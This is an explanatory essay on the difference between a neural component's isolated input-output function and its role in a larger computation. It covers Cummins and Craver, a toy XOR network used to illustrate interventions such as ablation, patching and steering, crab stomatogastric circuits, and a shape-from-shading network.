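# The role of a neural component in a larger computation versus its isolated input-output function

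## Two ways to say what a component does

Brains and artificial neural networks both consist of many small parts that pass signals to one another, and much of the research on them involves describing what individual parts do. A neuroscientist records from a nerve cell and reports that it fires when a bar of light drifts to the left. An engineer examines a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and reports that one of its units becomes active on the names of cities. A component is anything described in this way as a single part, such as a neuron or a learned feature, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons that a researcher treats as one thing.

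An isolated description of a component covers its inputs and outputs and leaves out the system around it. A description of its role covers what it contributes to a specified capacity of the whole system, given how the parts fit together. The two descriptions often disagree and support different predictions about what will happen when someone removes the component, replaces its signal or amplifies it. Philosophers of science developed most of this distinction using hearts and kidneys as examples.

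### Functions as contributions to a capacity

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that "the function of the heart is to pump blood" helps to explain an ability of the larger system, in this case the ability to move food, oxygen and waste around the body. Philosophers used to read the statement as an explanation of why animals have hearts. Cummins objected that pumping does not cause the heart to be there, and that nobody can deduce a heart from circulation, because an artificial pump would circulate the blood as well.

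Cummins's definition is roughly that a part x of a system s has the function of φ-ing in s, relative to an analysis of how s does some larger thing, ψ, if x can φ in s and the analysis succeeds in explaining ψ partly by citing that ability. For the heart, φ is pumping and ψ is transport. A part's function therefore depends on the analysis. In Cummins's example, a worker on an assembly line can do many things, and the worker's function on the line is whichever of them explains how the line makes its product. If the line makes two products, a skill that is irrelevant to one may be the worker's function in making the other.

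Under this definition, a part can have a function even if the system would work without it. Cummins gives the example of his left kidney, whose function is to clear waste from his blood even though a healthy right kidney could keep his blood clean alone. A surgeon who removed the left kidney and found the blood still clean would be wrong to conclude that it had done nothing. Researchers who study a network by deleting parts of it can make the same mistake. The definition also doesn't require a function to aid survival. Cummins pointed out that biologists would still say a pigeon's wings have the function of enabling it to fly even if flying stopped helping pigeons survive.

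Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, accepted Cummins's outline but objected that Cummins requires the parts to be organized and hardly explains what that organization is. The volume of a glass of gin is the sum of the volumes of its portions, however one stirs them. The circulatory system, by contrast, depends on how its parts are organized, since a kidney cannot replace a heart, and a heart joined to the wrong vessels circulates nothing. On Craver's account, describing a part's role in a mechanism means saying where the part is, when it acts and which other parts it acts on, so a diagram with the word "pump" in a box is only a rough draft of such a description.

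Craver then separated three ways of describing the same activity. An isolated description includes nothing outside the part except what crosses its boundary. A contextual description gives the part's contribution to a larger mechanism. A constitutive description gives the smaller parts whose joint activity makes up the activity being described. "The heart contracts" is an isolated description, because a heart can keep contracting outside a body, which Craver illustrates with B-movies. The constitutive description of that contraction concerns muscle cells. "The heart expels blood" is contextual, because blood is not part of the heart. "The heart pumps blood through the circulatory system" also requires suitably arranged veins and arteries, and "the heart distributes oxygen and calories" requires that the blood contain them. Two people who both claim to give "the role" of a part may therefore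 be including quite different amounts of context.

With these terms Craver could point to an ambiguity in Cummins, who had summed up a function as a capacity "singled out by its role in an analysis" of a larger capacity. The function could be the capacity itself (contraction), with the role only distinguishing it from the other things hearts do, or it could be the role. A person can know one without the other. Someone can know that spark plugs make sparks without knowing what the sparks are for in an engine, or know that the engine needs an ignition source at a certain moment without knowing which part supplies it or how. Craver thought a complete description gives both the capacity and the role.

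### Who chooses the capacity?

If a role exists only relative to a capacity, someone has to choose the capacity, and critics objected that this allows silly functions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* collects the standard examples. Dirt stuck in a pipe could have the function of regulating the flow if it happened to act as a one-way valve, and thumping could be a function of the heart because doctors listen to it.

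Cummins accepted the relativity but tried to limit the problems it causes. He proposed that an analysis is more worthwhile the simpler the parts' abilities are than the ability they explain, the more they differ from it in kind, and the more complex the organization of the parts is. Explaining the noise of the circulatory system as the combined noises of its organs does badly on all three criteria. He admitted that the criteria give a sliding scale with no sharp line.

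Craver went further and argued that the dependence on a point of view cannot be eliminated. He thought other explanations share it, since anyone who explains an event by its causes, or an activity by its parts, has also chosen what to explain. Making thumping sounds seems an absurd function for the heart only until someone describes a mechanism in which the sounds matter, such as medical diagnosis or possibly the development of hearing in a fetus. Once someone has chosen a capacity to explain, a claim about a part's role in it is true only if the part is in the right place at the right time, and moving, removing or replacing it has the consequences that the role implies. Craver also answered the objection that a broken part can have no function on this theory because it can no longer do anything. He said that we recognize a diseased kidney as a kidney by its position, connections and tissue,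 and then assign it the role that kidneys have in that type of mechanism.

A more recent paper, *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, challenges Craver's further claim that the levels of a mechanism, with parts inside parts, are real features of the world. Investigators use functions to decide what counts as a part and which interactions matter, so if functions depend on a point of view, the levels must as well. The paper's example is ephaptic coupling, in which neurons affect one another through the electric fields around them. This mechanism cuts across the levels that one gets by starting from synapses, the ordinary junctions between neurons. The objection to Craver's metaphysics seems fair, but it does much less to undermine the experimental use of roles. Investigators choose which capacity to ask about, but their choice doesn't determine whether a given component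 contributes to it.

### Input and output, alone and in context

It is tempting to equate the isolated description with "what activates it" and the role with "what it does to the output". That runs together two distinctions. One is between the input side of a component and its output side, or, in a neuroscientist's terms, between its receptive field and its projective field. The other is between the component alone and the component in its system. They cross, which gives four descriptions:

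| | Component alone | Component in its system |
|---|---|---|
| **Input side** | Local function: the fixed mapping from its direct inputs to its activity | Tuning: which stimuli or texts, given to the whole system, make it active |
| **Output side** | What its outgoing weights favour, whatever the rest of the system does | Downstream effect: what changes later on when its activity changes |

A cell's tuning strictly describes the cell together with the processing upstream of it, though it is often treated as a description of the cell alone. If a cell deep in the visual system responds to faces, that response also depends on the retina and every stage in between, because the cell receives only signals from other cells. A change upstream may therefore alter the tuning while the cell's own properties stay the same.

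The lower left cell of the table causes the opposite confusion. In a language model, a researcher can list the words that a component pushes the model towards by combining the component's outgoing weights with the matrix that the model uses to score words. This can be done without running the model on any text, and the list doesn't show whether later components amplify the push, cancel it or are unaffected by it. The list can still look like a description of the component's role because it is about output.

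Philosophers of mind have a parallel dispute over meaning, and their standard example is a frog. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1968), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, a reprint of a 1959 paper, described fibres running from the frog's eye that they were tempted to call "bug perceivers". According to the passage excerpted in Active Archives' *A system for detecting an accessible bug*, such a fibre responds best when a small dark object enters its field of view, stops, and then moves about intermittently. Frogs snap at almost anything small, dark and moving, so philosophers disagree about whether the signal means "small dark moving thing" or "food". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the main positions. Fred Dretske and Karen Neander focus on the signal's input. Dretske holds that a signal represents what it has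 the function of indicating, while Neander holds that it represents what the visual system evolved to respond to. Since the frog's eye is not sensitive to nutritional value, evolution cannot have selected it for responding to that, so Neander concludes that the signal represents something small, dark and moving. Ruth Millikan focuses on what uses the signal, which here is the machinery that catches prey. Snapping helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so she concludes that the signal means frog food. If a lead pellet flies past the frog and triggers the signal, the signal is false on Millikan's theory but true on Neander's. All three theories rely on a history of selection or learning, which neither an isolated description nor a Cummins-style role includes. No experiment on the fibre would resolve the dispute, because both sides can agree about what makes it fire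 and what the tongue does next. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the proposed solutions is convincing.

### A network small enough to check by hand

An artificial network with two internal units is enough to pull the four descriptions apart. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and the units compute

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

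where max(0, z) leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. Cinar and Gaussier (2017), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, a set of lecture slides, present a network of this form from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. Its task is XOR, which means giving 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. The readout h1 − 2h2 does that. If one keeps both units exactly as they are and changes only the readout, the same pair will also compute OR (at least one input is 1) and AND (both are).

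| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | XOR: h1 − 2h2 | OR: h1 − h2 | AND: h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The unit h2 is active only on (1,1). It is an AND detector in all three networks, by both its local function and its tuning. A researcher who could observe only h2 and its inputs could not tell which of the three networks it was in.

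Forcing h2 to zero on the input (1,1) changes the XOR network's output from 0 to 2, the OR network's from 1 to 2, and the AND network's from 1 to 0. When active, h2 cancelled h1's entire contribution in the XOR network, reduced the output from 2 to 1 in the OR network, and supplied the entire output in the AND network.

The OR case also shows that a component's role depends on which capacity the investigator chooses. Suppose that whoever uses this network only checks whether the output is above 0.5. Zeroing h2 then doesn't change the result of that check for any of the four inputs. So h2 has a role in the capacity "output exactly 1 when at least one input is on" but none in the capacity "go above 0.5 when at least one input is on", even though the weights and the experiment are the same. Once the investigator has picked the capacity, whether h2 has a role in it can be calculated, and that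 is about as much objectivity as Craver's answer needs.

Tuning can also change. If we put an inverter in front of each input, then x1 = 1 − z1 and x2 = 1 − z2, where z1 and z2 are the external inputs. The weights and local function of h2 stay the same, but the unit now becomes active only when z1 and z2 are both 0. Anyone who tested it with stimuli would say it detects the absence of both inputs.

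### Interventions

Forcing h2 to zero is an example of an intervention: the experimenter sets a component's activity from outside and observes what changes. Write y(x) for the system's normal output on input x, and y(x; c ← v) for its output when the experimenter holds component c at the value v and lets everything after it run as usual. The downstream effect is the difference:

Δ(x) = y(x; c ← v) − y(x)

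In the toy networks the output is a weighted sum, w1·h1 + w2·h2, and for an intervention on h2 the formula reduces to

Δ(x) = w2 · (v − h2(x))

The weight w2, which is −2 for XOR, −1 for OR and +1 for AND, is a fact about the system beyond the component. The component's local function and whatever lies upstream determine h2(x), and the experimenter chooses v. An isolated description of h2's activity, however thorough, supplies only h2(x), not w2 or v.

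Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution. Experimenters do this either by setting the activity to zero or by replacing it with its average over some set of inputs, and the choice matters. If the four inputs are equally common, the average of h2 is 0.25, and the effects come out like this:

| Change in output | XOR | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| h2 set to 0, input (1,1) | +2 | +1 | −1 |
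| h2 set to 0, any other input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 set to 0.25, input (1,1) | +1.5 | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| h2 set to 0.25, any other input | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

Zeroing removes the unit's entire contribution. Averaging keeps its typical contribution and removes only the information about which input is present, but it also disturbs inputs on which the unit had been idle. Across the XOR network's four inputs, the output changes from averaging sum to zero, whereas zeroing raises the mean output by 0.5. Neither is the correct ablation in general, so a claim that "ablating the unit changes the output by so much" is incomplete unless it specifies what value replaced the unit's activation.

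Zeroing h2 has no effect for three of the four inputs because h2 is already zero for those inputs. Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, makes a related point about brains. Some philosophers hold that a brain part's function changes whenever its context does, but Barack distinguishes having a function from performing it. A region that signals the direction of motion keeps that function while the animal looks at a still scene. Barack allows that some changes of context, including certain changes in the network a part belongs to, do alter what the part is competent to do. In the toy case, switching the input from (0,1) to (1,1) affects only whether h2 exercises its role, while rewriting the readout changes the role.

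Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. In each network, h2 is 1 on input (1,1), so we can patch that value into a run on (0,1). The AND network's output then rises from 0 to 1, as if both inputs were on, which fits the label "AND detector". The OR network's output drops from the correct value of 1 to 0. The XOR network's output falls from 1 to −1, a value it never gives without intervention, because no input makes h1 and h2 both equal 1. Interventions can therefore produce artefacts.

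Steering means amplifying an internal activity, or adding to it, to push a model's output towards some concept. Adding an amount a to h2 changes the output by w2·a. If an engineer knows h2 as the AND detector, they might turn it up to make the output more like "both". This works in the AND network, but in the other two the output goes down. In the OR network, a lower output is a weaker signal that any input is on. Steering a component based on a label derived from what activates it therefore involves guessing the sign of its outgoing weight.

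In larger networks, the simple product no longer works. More layers of units like h1 and h2 lie between the component and the output, so there is no single w2 to look up, and the effect of a change depends on the input, the size of the change, and what the other components are doing. The definition of Δ(x) still holds, but one has to measure Δ(x) separately for each input.

### The parts of a transformer

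Most language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each position in the text. This list is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back. An attention head moves information from earlier positions to later ones. It assigns weights, which sum to one, to the current position and all earlier ones, then adds a transformed weighted average of their contents to the current position. Other layers consist of neurons, which work on one position at a time and each have a simple local function much like that of h1 or h2.

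At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. It then turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, a researcher can calculate a head's direct effect on a logit, much as one can read −2·h2 off the XOR network. But later layers also take the head's output as input, and their own outputs may change as a result, so the head's total effect on the logit can differ from its direct effect in size, and sometimes in sign.

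## Rhythm-generating neurons in the crustacean stomach

Most descriptions of a component on its own isolate it only on paper, because nobody can remove the component and keep it working. An exception is the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Researchers can dissect it out, keep it alive in a dish, isolate one cell from the others and record what that cell does.

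The ganglion of the crab *Cancer borealis* has 26 or 27 neurons of fourteen types, according to *When complex neuronal structures may not matter* (2017), and a lobster's has about 30. Every animal has the same types, and researchers can identify a neuron's type by the nerve it runs along and the muscle it moves. Two laboratories can therefore study the same cell in different animals, which is almost never possible in a mammal's brain.

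These neurons produce two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm pumps and filters food at the back of the stomach. It runs all the time, and one cycle takes about a second. The gastric mill rhythm moves three teeth that grind the food. It needs a trigger from neurons elsewhere in the nervous system, and a cycle takes 6 to 10 seconds, as *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* (2021) reports. Both rhythms consist of bursts, which are clusters of electrical pulses separated by silence. In the pyloric cycle, the anterior burster (AB) and the two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons burst together, followed by the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and then the pyloric (PY) neurons. According to the standard account in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis* (2018), AB and the PD neurons set the pace. They inhibit LP and PY once per cycle,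 and LP and PY fire between these periods of inhibition.

### Which cells burst alone

The PD neurons burst on every cycle, and physiologists used to think these neurons generated the bursts by themselves. Miller and Selverston (1982), in *Mechanisms underlying pattern generation in lobster stomatogastric ganglion*, tested this by isolating pyloric neurons one at a time. They loaded the neighbouring cells with a dye that made them vulnerable to light, killed them by illuminating them, and blocked all outside input to the ganglion.

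Only AB kept bursting. The PD neurons fired steadily, so their bursts in the intact ganglion must depend on something outside them, most obviously AB, which has direct electrical connections to them.

The division between one cell that generates the rhythm and several that follow it did not hold when Miller and Selverston stimulated the stomatogastric nerve, which carries signals into the ganglion. The PD neurons began to burst and continued for up to a minute after the stimulation ended. LP and another pyloric neuron, the ventricular dilator (VD), burst as well. Ordinary excitation would not be expected to last that long, so the result fits neuromodulation better, in which a chemical changes how a cell's membrane responds to its other inputs.

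By itself, PD can thus either fire steadily or burst, depending on the chemical conditions. The weights of h2 in the XOR network fixed its local function permanently, but a living neuron's local function can change with its chemical surroundings. A report of what a neuron does in isolation is therefore incomplete unless it describes those surroundings.

Miller and Selverston also killed several pyloric neurons, including AB, and left the others connected. With outside inputs blocked, the remaining network produced no pattern until a short stimulus to the nerve set off an episode of coordinated bursting. Since they had killed other cells too, we can't tell from the initial silence what removing AB alone would do. The later bursting does show that the surviving cells can produce a coordinated pattern without AB, the network's only spontaneous burster. As in Cummins's kidney example, it doesn't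 follow that AB has no role in the normal rhythm.

### A rhythm from two cells that do not burst

In most of the well-studied versions of the gastric mill rhythm, by contrast, the core is a pair of neurons, Int1 and LG, that inhibit each other and burst in alternation (*Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation*, 2025). Such a pair is called a half-centre oscillator.

The idea comes from work on walking. Calabrese and Marder (2026), in *Blue plaque review series*, describe how Thomas Graham Brown cut the sensory nerves from a cat's hind legs, severed its spinal cord, and still recorded the ankle muscles alternating as they do in a step. In work published from 1911 onward, he proposed that the spinal cord contains two centres that inhibit each other. He also saw that mutual inhibition doesn't guarantee a rhythm, since one side might keep the other silent. He suggested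 that each side's turn ends because the active side tires, the silent side rebounds from its inhibition, or both.

One experiment that Calabrese and Marder reproduce shows the whole cycle. Sorensen and colleagues took a living neuron from the circuit that drives a leech's heartbeat, blocked its natural synaptic input, and paired it with an electronic neuron built to behave like it. Both fired steadily. Then the experimenters switched on artificial inhibitory synapses between the two, and the following happened:

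1. One neuron fell silent under the other's inhibition, while the other kept firing.
2. In the silent neuron, the inhibition activated the H current, an inward current that switches on when a cell's voltage is low and slowly pushes the voltage back up.
3. In the active neuron, a slow calcium current first raised the firing rate and then faded, so the rate dropped.
4. When the rate was low enough, the silent neuron broke through, began firing and inhibited its partner. The two had swapped places, and the cycle began again.

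The experimenters gave the living neuron no current except the synaptic one, so its local function did not change. It went from steady firing to bursting only because of what it was connected to.

Morozova, Newstein and colleagues (2022), in *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation*, did a similar experiment with crab gastric mill (GM) neurons, which help move the stomach's teeth. An isolated GM neuron is silent, and it fires steadily when its voltage is raised. The experimenters connected two of them with a dynamic clamp, a computer that reads each cell's voltage many times a second, calculates the current a simulated synapse or ion channel would pass at that voltage, and injects it. With mutual inhibition and an added H current, the two cells burst in alternation. Because this rhythm depends on a new membrane current as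 well as new connections, the leech experiment is better evidence that connections alone can produce a rhythm.

In the crab experiment, Morozova and colleagues could also control how each cell's turn at firing ends. A cell inhibits its partner only while its own voltage is above a certain level, the synaptic threshold. In "escape", the silent cell rises above its threshold while its partner is still active, and stops the partner from firing. In "release", the active cell falls below its threshold first, which ends the inhibition and lets the silent cell fire. They could switch a circuit from escape to release by changing only the threshold.

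| | Escape | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Which cell ends the burst | The silent one | The active one |
| Synaptic threshold used | −54 to −50 mV | −38 to −30 mV |
| Average share of the cycle that a cell spends bursting | 19.5% | 42.4% |
| Effect of more H current | Faster rhythm | Slower rhythm |
| Effect of warming | Rhythm holds up well | Rhythm is fragile |
| Effect of adding a neuromodulator's current | Little | Restores lost oscillations |

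The H current has opposite effects on the rhythm in escape and release because a different cell sets the cycle length in each. In escape, the length of a cycle depends on how fast the silent cell recovers, which the H current speeds up. In release, it depends on how long the active cell keeps firing, which the H current prolongs. Knowing exactly what the H current does to a single GM neuron is therefore not enough to predict whether more of it would speed up the rhythm.

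Morozova and colleagues concluded that it is also practically impossible to identify the mechanism from undisturbed spiking alone. The share of the cycle spent bursting differed on average between the two circuits, but many other features of their output were statistically indistinguishable over a range of settings.

### Neurons that change circuits

Neurons in the crab's ganglion do not divide cleanly into pyloric and gastric mill circuits, although diagrams usually assign each neuron to one or the other. Every gastric motor neuron except one can fire in time with the pyloric rhythm, and the IC neuron, usually listed as pyloric, moves muscles in three regions of the stomach. These neurons take part in different circuits at different times, much as some attention heads serve different purposes in different tasks.

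A neuron can change circuits in two ways, and the standard equation for its voltage V keeps them apart:

C · dV/dt = I_applied − I_own(V, x) − I_syn(V, V_partners)

C is the cell's capacitance, the amount of charge needed to change its voltage. I_applied is whatever current an experimenter injects. I_own is the current through the cell's own ion channels, whose state is x, and I_syn is the current that arrives from other cells. A neuromodulator that alters I_own changes the cell's local function. If only I_syn changes, the cell is following the same rule with different inputs. To tell which has happened, an experimenter can cut the cell off from its partners and inject the same pulse of current before and after the switch. A different response means that the cell itself has changed. (Synaptic strength is a borderline case, since a synapse belongs partly to the receiving cell. Counting it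 as input is a convention, though a useful one.)

The lobster's VD neuron normally bursts with the pyloric rhythm. In 1989, Scott Hooper and Maurice Moulins reported that stimulating a sensory pathway made VD lose the membrane properties that let it generate bursts. As a result, VD dropped out of the pyloric rhythm and fired instead with the network that drives the cardiac sac, a region at the front of the stomach.

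The crab's LPG neuron can join the gastric mill network while still participating in the pyloric network. Normally it is active only with the pyloric rhythm, because it is electrically connected to the pyloric pacemaker cells. *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* (2024) reports that when experimenters bathe the ganglion in the neuropeptide Gly¹-SIFamide and silence or kill the LP neuron, LPG alternates between long, slow bursts in time with the gastric mill rhythm and short, fast bursts in time with the pyloric rhythm. The peptide enables LPG to burst slowly without synaptic input. However, the neuron's behavior in isolation doesn't fully predict its behavior in the circuit. Drugs that block particular ion currents disrupt the slow bursting more when LPG is active in both networks than when it has no synaptic contact with the pyloric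 network.

The clearest case of a neuron switching rhythms through synaptic drive alone is a computer model that Gutierrez, O'Leary and Marder published in 2013. In its code, Gutierrez's *Competing oscillator 5-cell circuit and Parameterscape plotting*, one pair of mutually inhibitory cells forms a fast oscillator, another pair forms a slow one, and both connect to a fifth "hub" neuron. The hub has an electrical connection to one cell of each pair and receives inhibition from the other. When disconnected, it oscillates at a frequency between those of the two pairs. With weak electrical connections (a conductance of 2 nanosiemens) and strong inhibition (6 nanosiemens), the hub oscillates with the slow pair. When the two values are swapped, all five cells oscillate at one frequency. The hub's equations are identical in both runs. *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate*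 (2026) uses the same arrangement, with the fast pair representing the pyloric rhythm and the slow pair the gastric mill rhythm.

Gutierrez and Marder (2014), in *Modulation of a Single Neuron Has State-Dependent Actions on Circuit Dynamics*, then held the connections fixed and changed the hub. They found 143 model neurons that had very different ion conductances but, when isolated, all oscillated within 0.01 Hz of 0.5717 Hz, and they put each one in the hub position. When inhibition was strong and electrical coupling weak, nearly all of them produced the same pattern, with the hub following the slow pair. When inhibition was weak and coupling strong, the pattern depended on which neuron was the hub. Some joined the fast pair, some joined the slow pair, and a few produced activity too irregular to classify.

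A hub neuron's isolated frequency failed to predict the circuit's behaviour here, but that does not mean all its isolated properties would. In another comparison, Gutierrez and Marder took two hubs that oscillated alone at 0.5705 and 0.5787 Hz and got entirely different behaviour from the same circuit. With one hub, a slow cell was silent and the other four cells oscillated at a moderate frequency. With the other, all five were active, three of them at a low frequency. In isolation, the first hub had long, high-amplitude oscillations, strong enough to synchronise its electrically connected partners, whereas the second's barely crossed threshold, so inhibition could suppress it. A fuller description of the isolated neurons would have included this difference, although nobody could have known that it mattered without looking at the circuit.

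### What the wiring diagram leaves open

Gutierrez and Marder concluded that a connectome, the complete map of a nervous system's connections, is a good enough guide to what one of their two circuits does, whichever hub it contains, but not to what the other does. The circuits have the same connectome and differ only in the strengths of some connections. Neuromodulators can alter those strengths, so they can also alter whether the connectome is a good enough guide.

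Knowing the cells' properties and the strengths of their connections helps a great deal in predicting the circuit's behaviour. This is trivially true in a simulation, because the computer calculates the behaviour from the cells' equations and the connection strengths. In the real ganglion it had to be tested, and an early test went fairly well. *Pattern generation in the lobster (Panulirus) stomatogastric ganglion. II. Pyloric network simulation* (1979) describes a model whose parameters were mostly measured from the cells, with some estimated, rather than fitted to the rhythm. On its first run, the model reproduced the firing order (PD, LP, PY), the gap between the PD and LP bursts, and a substantial PY burst that an earlier model had failed to simulate properly.

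The same model treated PD and AB as a single cell type. Three years later, Miller and Selverston showed that only AB bursts by itself when its inputs are blocked. That difference evidently didn't matter much for predicting the order of firing, but it matters a lot for predicting what happens when someone kills AB and leaves PD alive, an experiment that a model merging the two cells can't represent. A model's success at reproducing a circuit's normal output is therefore weak evidence that its components are right.

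Burghi, Schapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative prediction of intracellular dynamics and synaptic currents*, found the same problem in a circuit whose true synaptic currents they knew, a half-centre they had built from two crab GM neurons with a dynamic clamp. They trained models on the cells' voltages and on the noisy currents they had injected. On a scale where 1 means perfectly aligned spikes, one model scored 0.73 on new voltage data and another scored 0.80. Both predicted the size and timing of the synaptic currents reasonably well but got the shape of one of them wrong. Their total current was about right, but the models included part of the synaptic current, I_syn, in the current from the cell's own channels, I_own. A third model, whose synapses were constrained by some known biophysics, scored about 0.75 on voltage but recovered the shape of that synaptic current accurately.

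The division between I_own and I_syn matters when someone intervenes on the circuit. Two models can give the same total current while the circuit is intact but predict different behavior for a cell once its partner is removed, when I_syn drops to zero and only I_own remains.

Even a correct division holds only for the chemical state in which it was measured. With all inputs blocked, measurements of Miller and Selverston's reduced network would show connected cells with no burster among them, and the network did produce no pattern in that state. But nobody could tell from those measurements that a short stimulus to the nerve could start a pattern. Predicting that effect requires measuring the cells again with the nerve active or its chemicals in the dish.

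## A network that learned shape from shading

In the crab's ganglion, experimenters could kill a cell's neighbours and watch what it did without them. Physiologists who study the visual cortex usually have less information. They know which stimuli make a cell fire but often know little about where its signals go. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported in 1962 that single neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond better to bars of light at particular angles, and to edges between dark and light, than to spots. From then on, most researchers assumed that these neurons detect the boundaries of objects.

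Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, questioned whether a cell's function can be inferred from the stimuli that drive it. They trained an artificial network to judge the curvature of smoothly shaded surfaces, and it developed units that looked like bar and edge detectors. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) had already described the network in detail in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, a chapter for a course.

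### The task and the training

At any point, a curved surface bends most in one direction and least in the direction at right angles to it. The amounts of bending in these two directions are the principal curvatures. On the side of a tin can, the larger curvature is around the can, and the smaller, along its length, is zero. The network had to output both curvatures and the orientation of the larger one, regardless of the direction of the light or the surface's exact position in the image.

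The training set consisted of 2,000 computer-generated images of matte parabolic surfaces. Sejnowski and Lehky kept sharp boundaries out of the images so that the network could use only shading. Shading is ambiguous because a bump lit from above can look the same as a hollow lit from below. They dealt with this by always putting the light above and giving both curvatures the same sign, which allows domes and bowls but not saddles.

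The network had three layers:

- The 122 input units formed two overlaid grids of 61. Each unit compared the brightness of a small spot with that of its surroundings, as cells in the retina do. One grid preferred bright centres and the other dark ones.
- The 27 hidden units received signals from the input units and passed signals to the output units.
- The 24 output units formed a grid of six orientations by four rows. Two rows stood for the smaller curvature (one convex, one concave) and two for the larger.

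The activity of one output unit is ambiguous, since many combinations of curvature and orientation produce it. The pattern of activity across the units determines the curvature and orientation, much as comparing the responses of three types of receptor in the eye determines a colour.

The designers chose the input and output layers, and a learning algorithm called back-propagation set the weights of the connections to and from the hidden layer. After each image, the algorithm compared the outputs with the correct ones and changed every weight slightly to reduce the error. After about 40,000 presentations, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values. Training runs that started from different random weights reached the same correlation, and the network also worked on new images. It was weakest at estimating the amount of curvature, because the output units' preferred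 curvatures were too far apart for their responses to overlap, so comparing the responses revealed little about intermediate values.

A physiologist maps a cell's receptive field by finding where light excites the cell and where it inhibits it. For these hidden units, the incoming weights are the map. Most of the units had oriented receptive fields like those of simple cells, the neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) that respond to a bar or edge at a particular angle and place. Sejnowski and Lehky also tested the output units with bars of different positions, angles, widths and lengths. An output unit responded to a bar at its preferred angle anywhere in its receptive field, but less if the bar was too long. Some of V1's complex cells, whose responses depend less on position than those of simple cells, respond the same way.

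Someone who recorded from this network with the standard stimuli would therefore have found the standard cell types and described their tuning correctly, even though the network had never been given an edge to detect.

### What the outgoing connections added

Lehky and Sejnowski called the connections that a neuron makes with later stages its projective field, by analogy with the receptive field. In their network, the projective field of a hidden unit is its set of 24 outgoing weights. Sejnowski and Lehky distinguished three types of hidden unit with it:

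| What the outgoing weights distinguish | Receptive field | What the unit contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Orientations, but hardly convex from concave | Mostly oriented | The direction in which the surface bends most |
| Convex from concave, but hardly orientations | Mostly oriented | Whether the surface bulges or dips |
| The larger curvature from the smaller | Circular | Apparently, the ratio of the two curvatures |

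One unit of the second type, for example, strongly inhibited the output units for convex surfaces, whatever their preferred orientation. Its receptive field alone would not have shown this. A physiologist who saw only receptive fields could have picked out the third type but might well have grouped the first two as edge detectors. The toy unit h2 changed its role only from one network to the next, whereas here two groups of similar-looking units serve different purposes within one network, without anyone having designed them to.

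The network's projective fields were unusually easy to interpret for two reasons. The hidden units connect directly to the output, so no later processing amplifies or cancels their signals. Sejnowski and Lehky had also chosen the output code, so they knew what every output unit represented. A physiologist who traced a V1 cell's connections to the next stage would find more cells of uncertain function.

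The evidence for the three roles also comes mostly from reading the weights. The chapter reports that about 20 hidden units were enough for full performance and that the rest, which developed no pattern of connections, could be removed without loss. But it doesn't report how removing units of one type affected judgements of orientation or convexity. Sejnowski and Lehky warned that some receptive fields were irregular and that units might be working in combinations that can't be seen by examining units one at a time.

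### Do real edge cells do something else?

The network developed units with the receptive fields of edge detectors, though it never detects edges. Such a receptive field is therefore not enough to show that a cell's role is to detect edges. A single counterexample establishes this, however little the network resembles a brain.

The network alone does not show that cells in the cortex compute shape from shading. Sejnowski and Lehky wrote that finding contours is "not the only possible function" of simple cells, and the network supports that statement. They also wrote that the properties of cortical cells could serve "to detect shape from shading rather than edges". This wording suggests a choice between two jobs, but a V1 cell could contribute both to finding outlines and to judging curvature.

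The resemblance between the hidden units and simple cells is also weaker evidence than it looks. The designers required the output to distinguish orientations, which probably encouraged the hidden units to do so too. Lehky and Sejnowski's own argument also applies to their model. If training on many different tasks would produce oriented receptive fields, then finding them in the cortex tells us little about which task the cortex performs.

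Sejnowski and Lehky had some reasons to suspect that V1 uses shading. Most cells in the visual cortex prefer bars and edges, yet object boundaries take up little of most images. These cells also respond, though more weakly, to gradual changes in brightness. Sejnowski and Lehky suggested that these weaker responses might carry useful information, and proposed testing cortical cells with shaded surfaces like those used to train their network.

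Lee, Yang and colleagues (2002) later recorded from monkeys looking at shaded shapes. In *Neural activity in early visual cortex reflects behavioral experience*, they found that cells in V1 and the next area, V2, responded to a shape whose shading made it stand out from its neighbours, especially after the monkeys had used such images in a task. The response came late and depended on the surrounding shapes, so it differs from anything in the 1988 network, which received input from one small patch and had no connections from later layers back to earlier ones.

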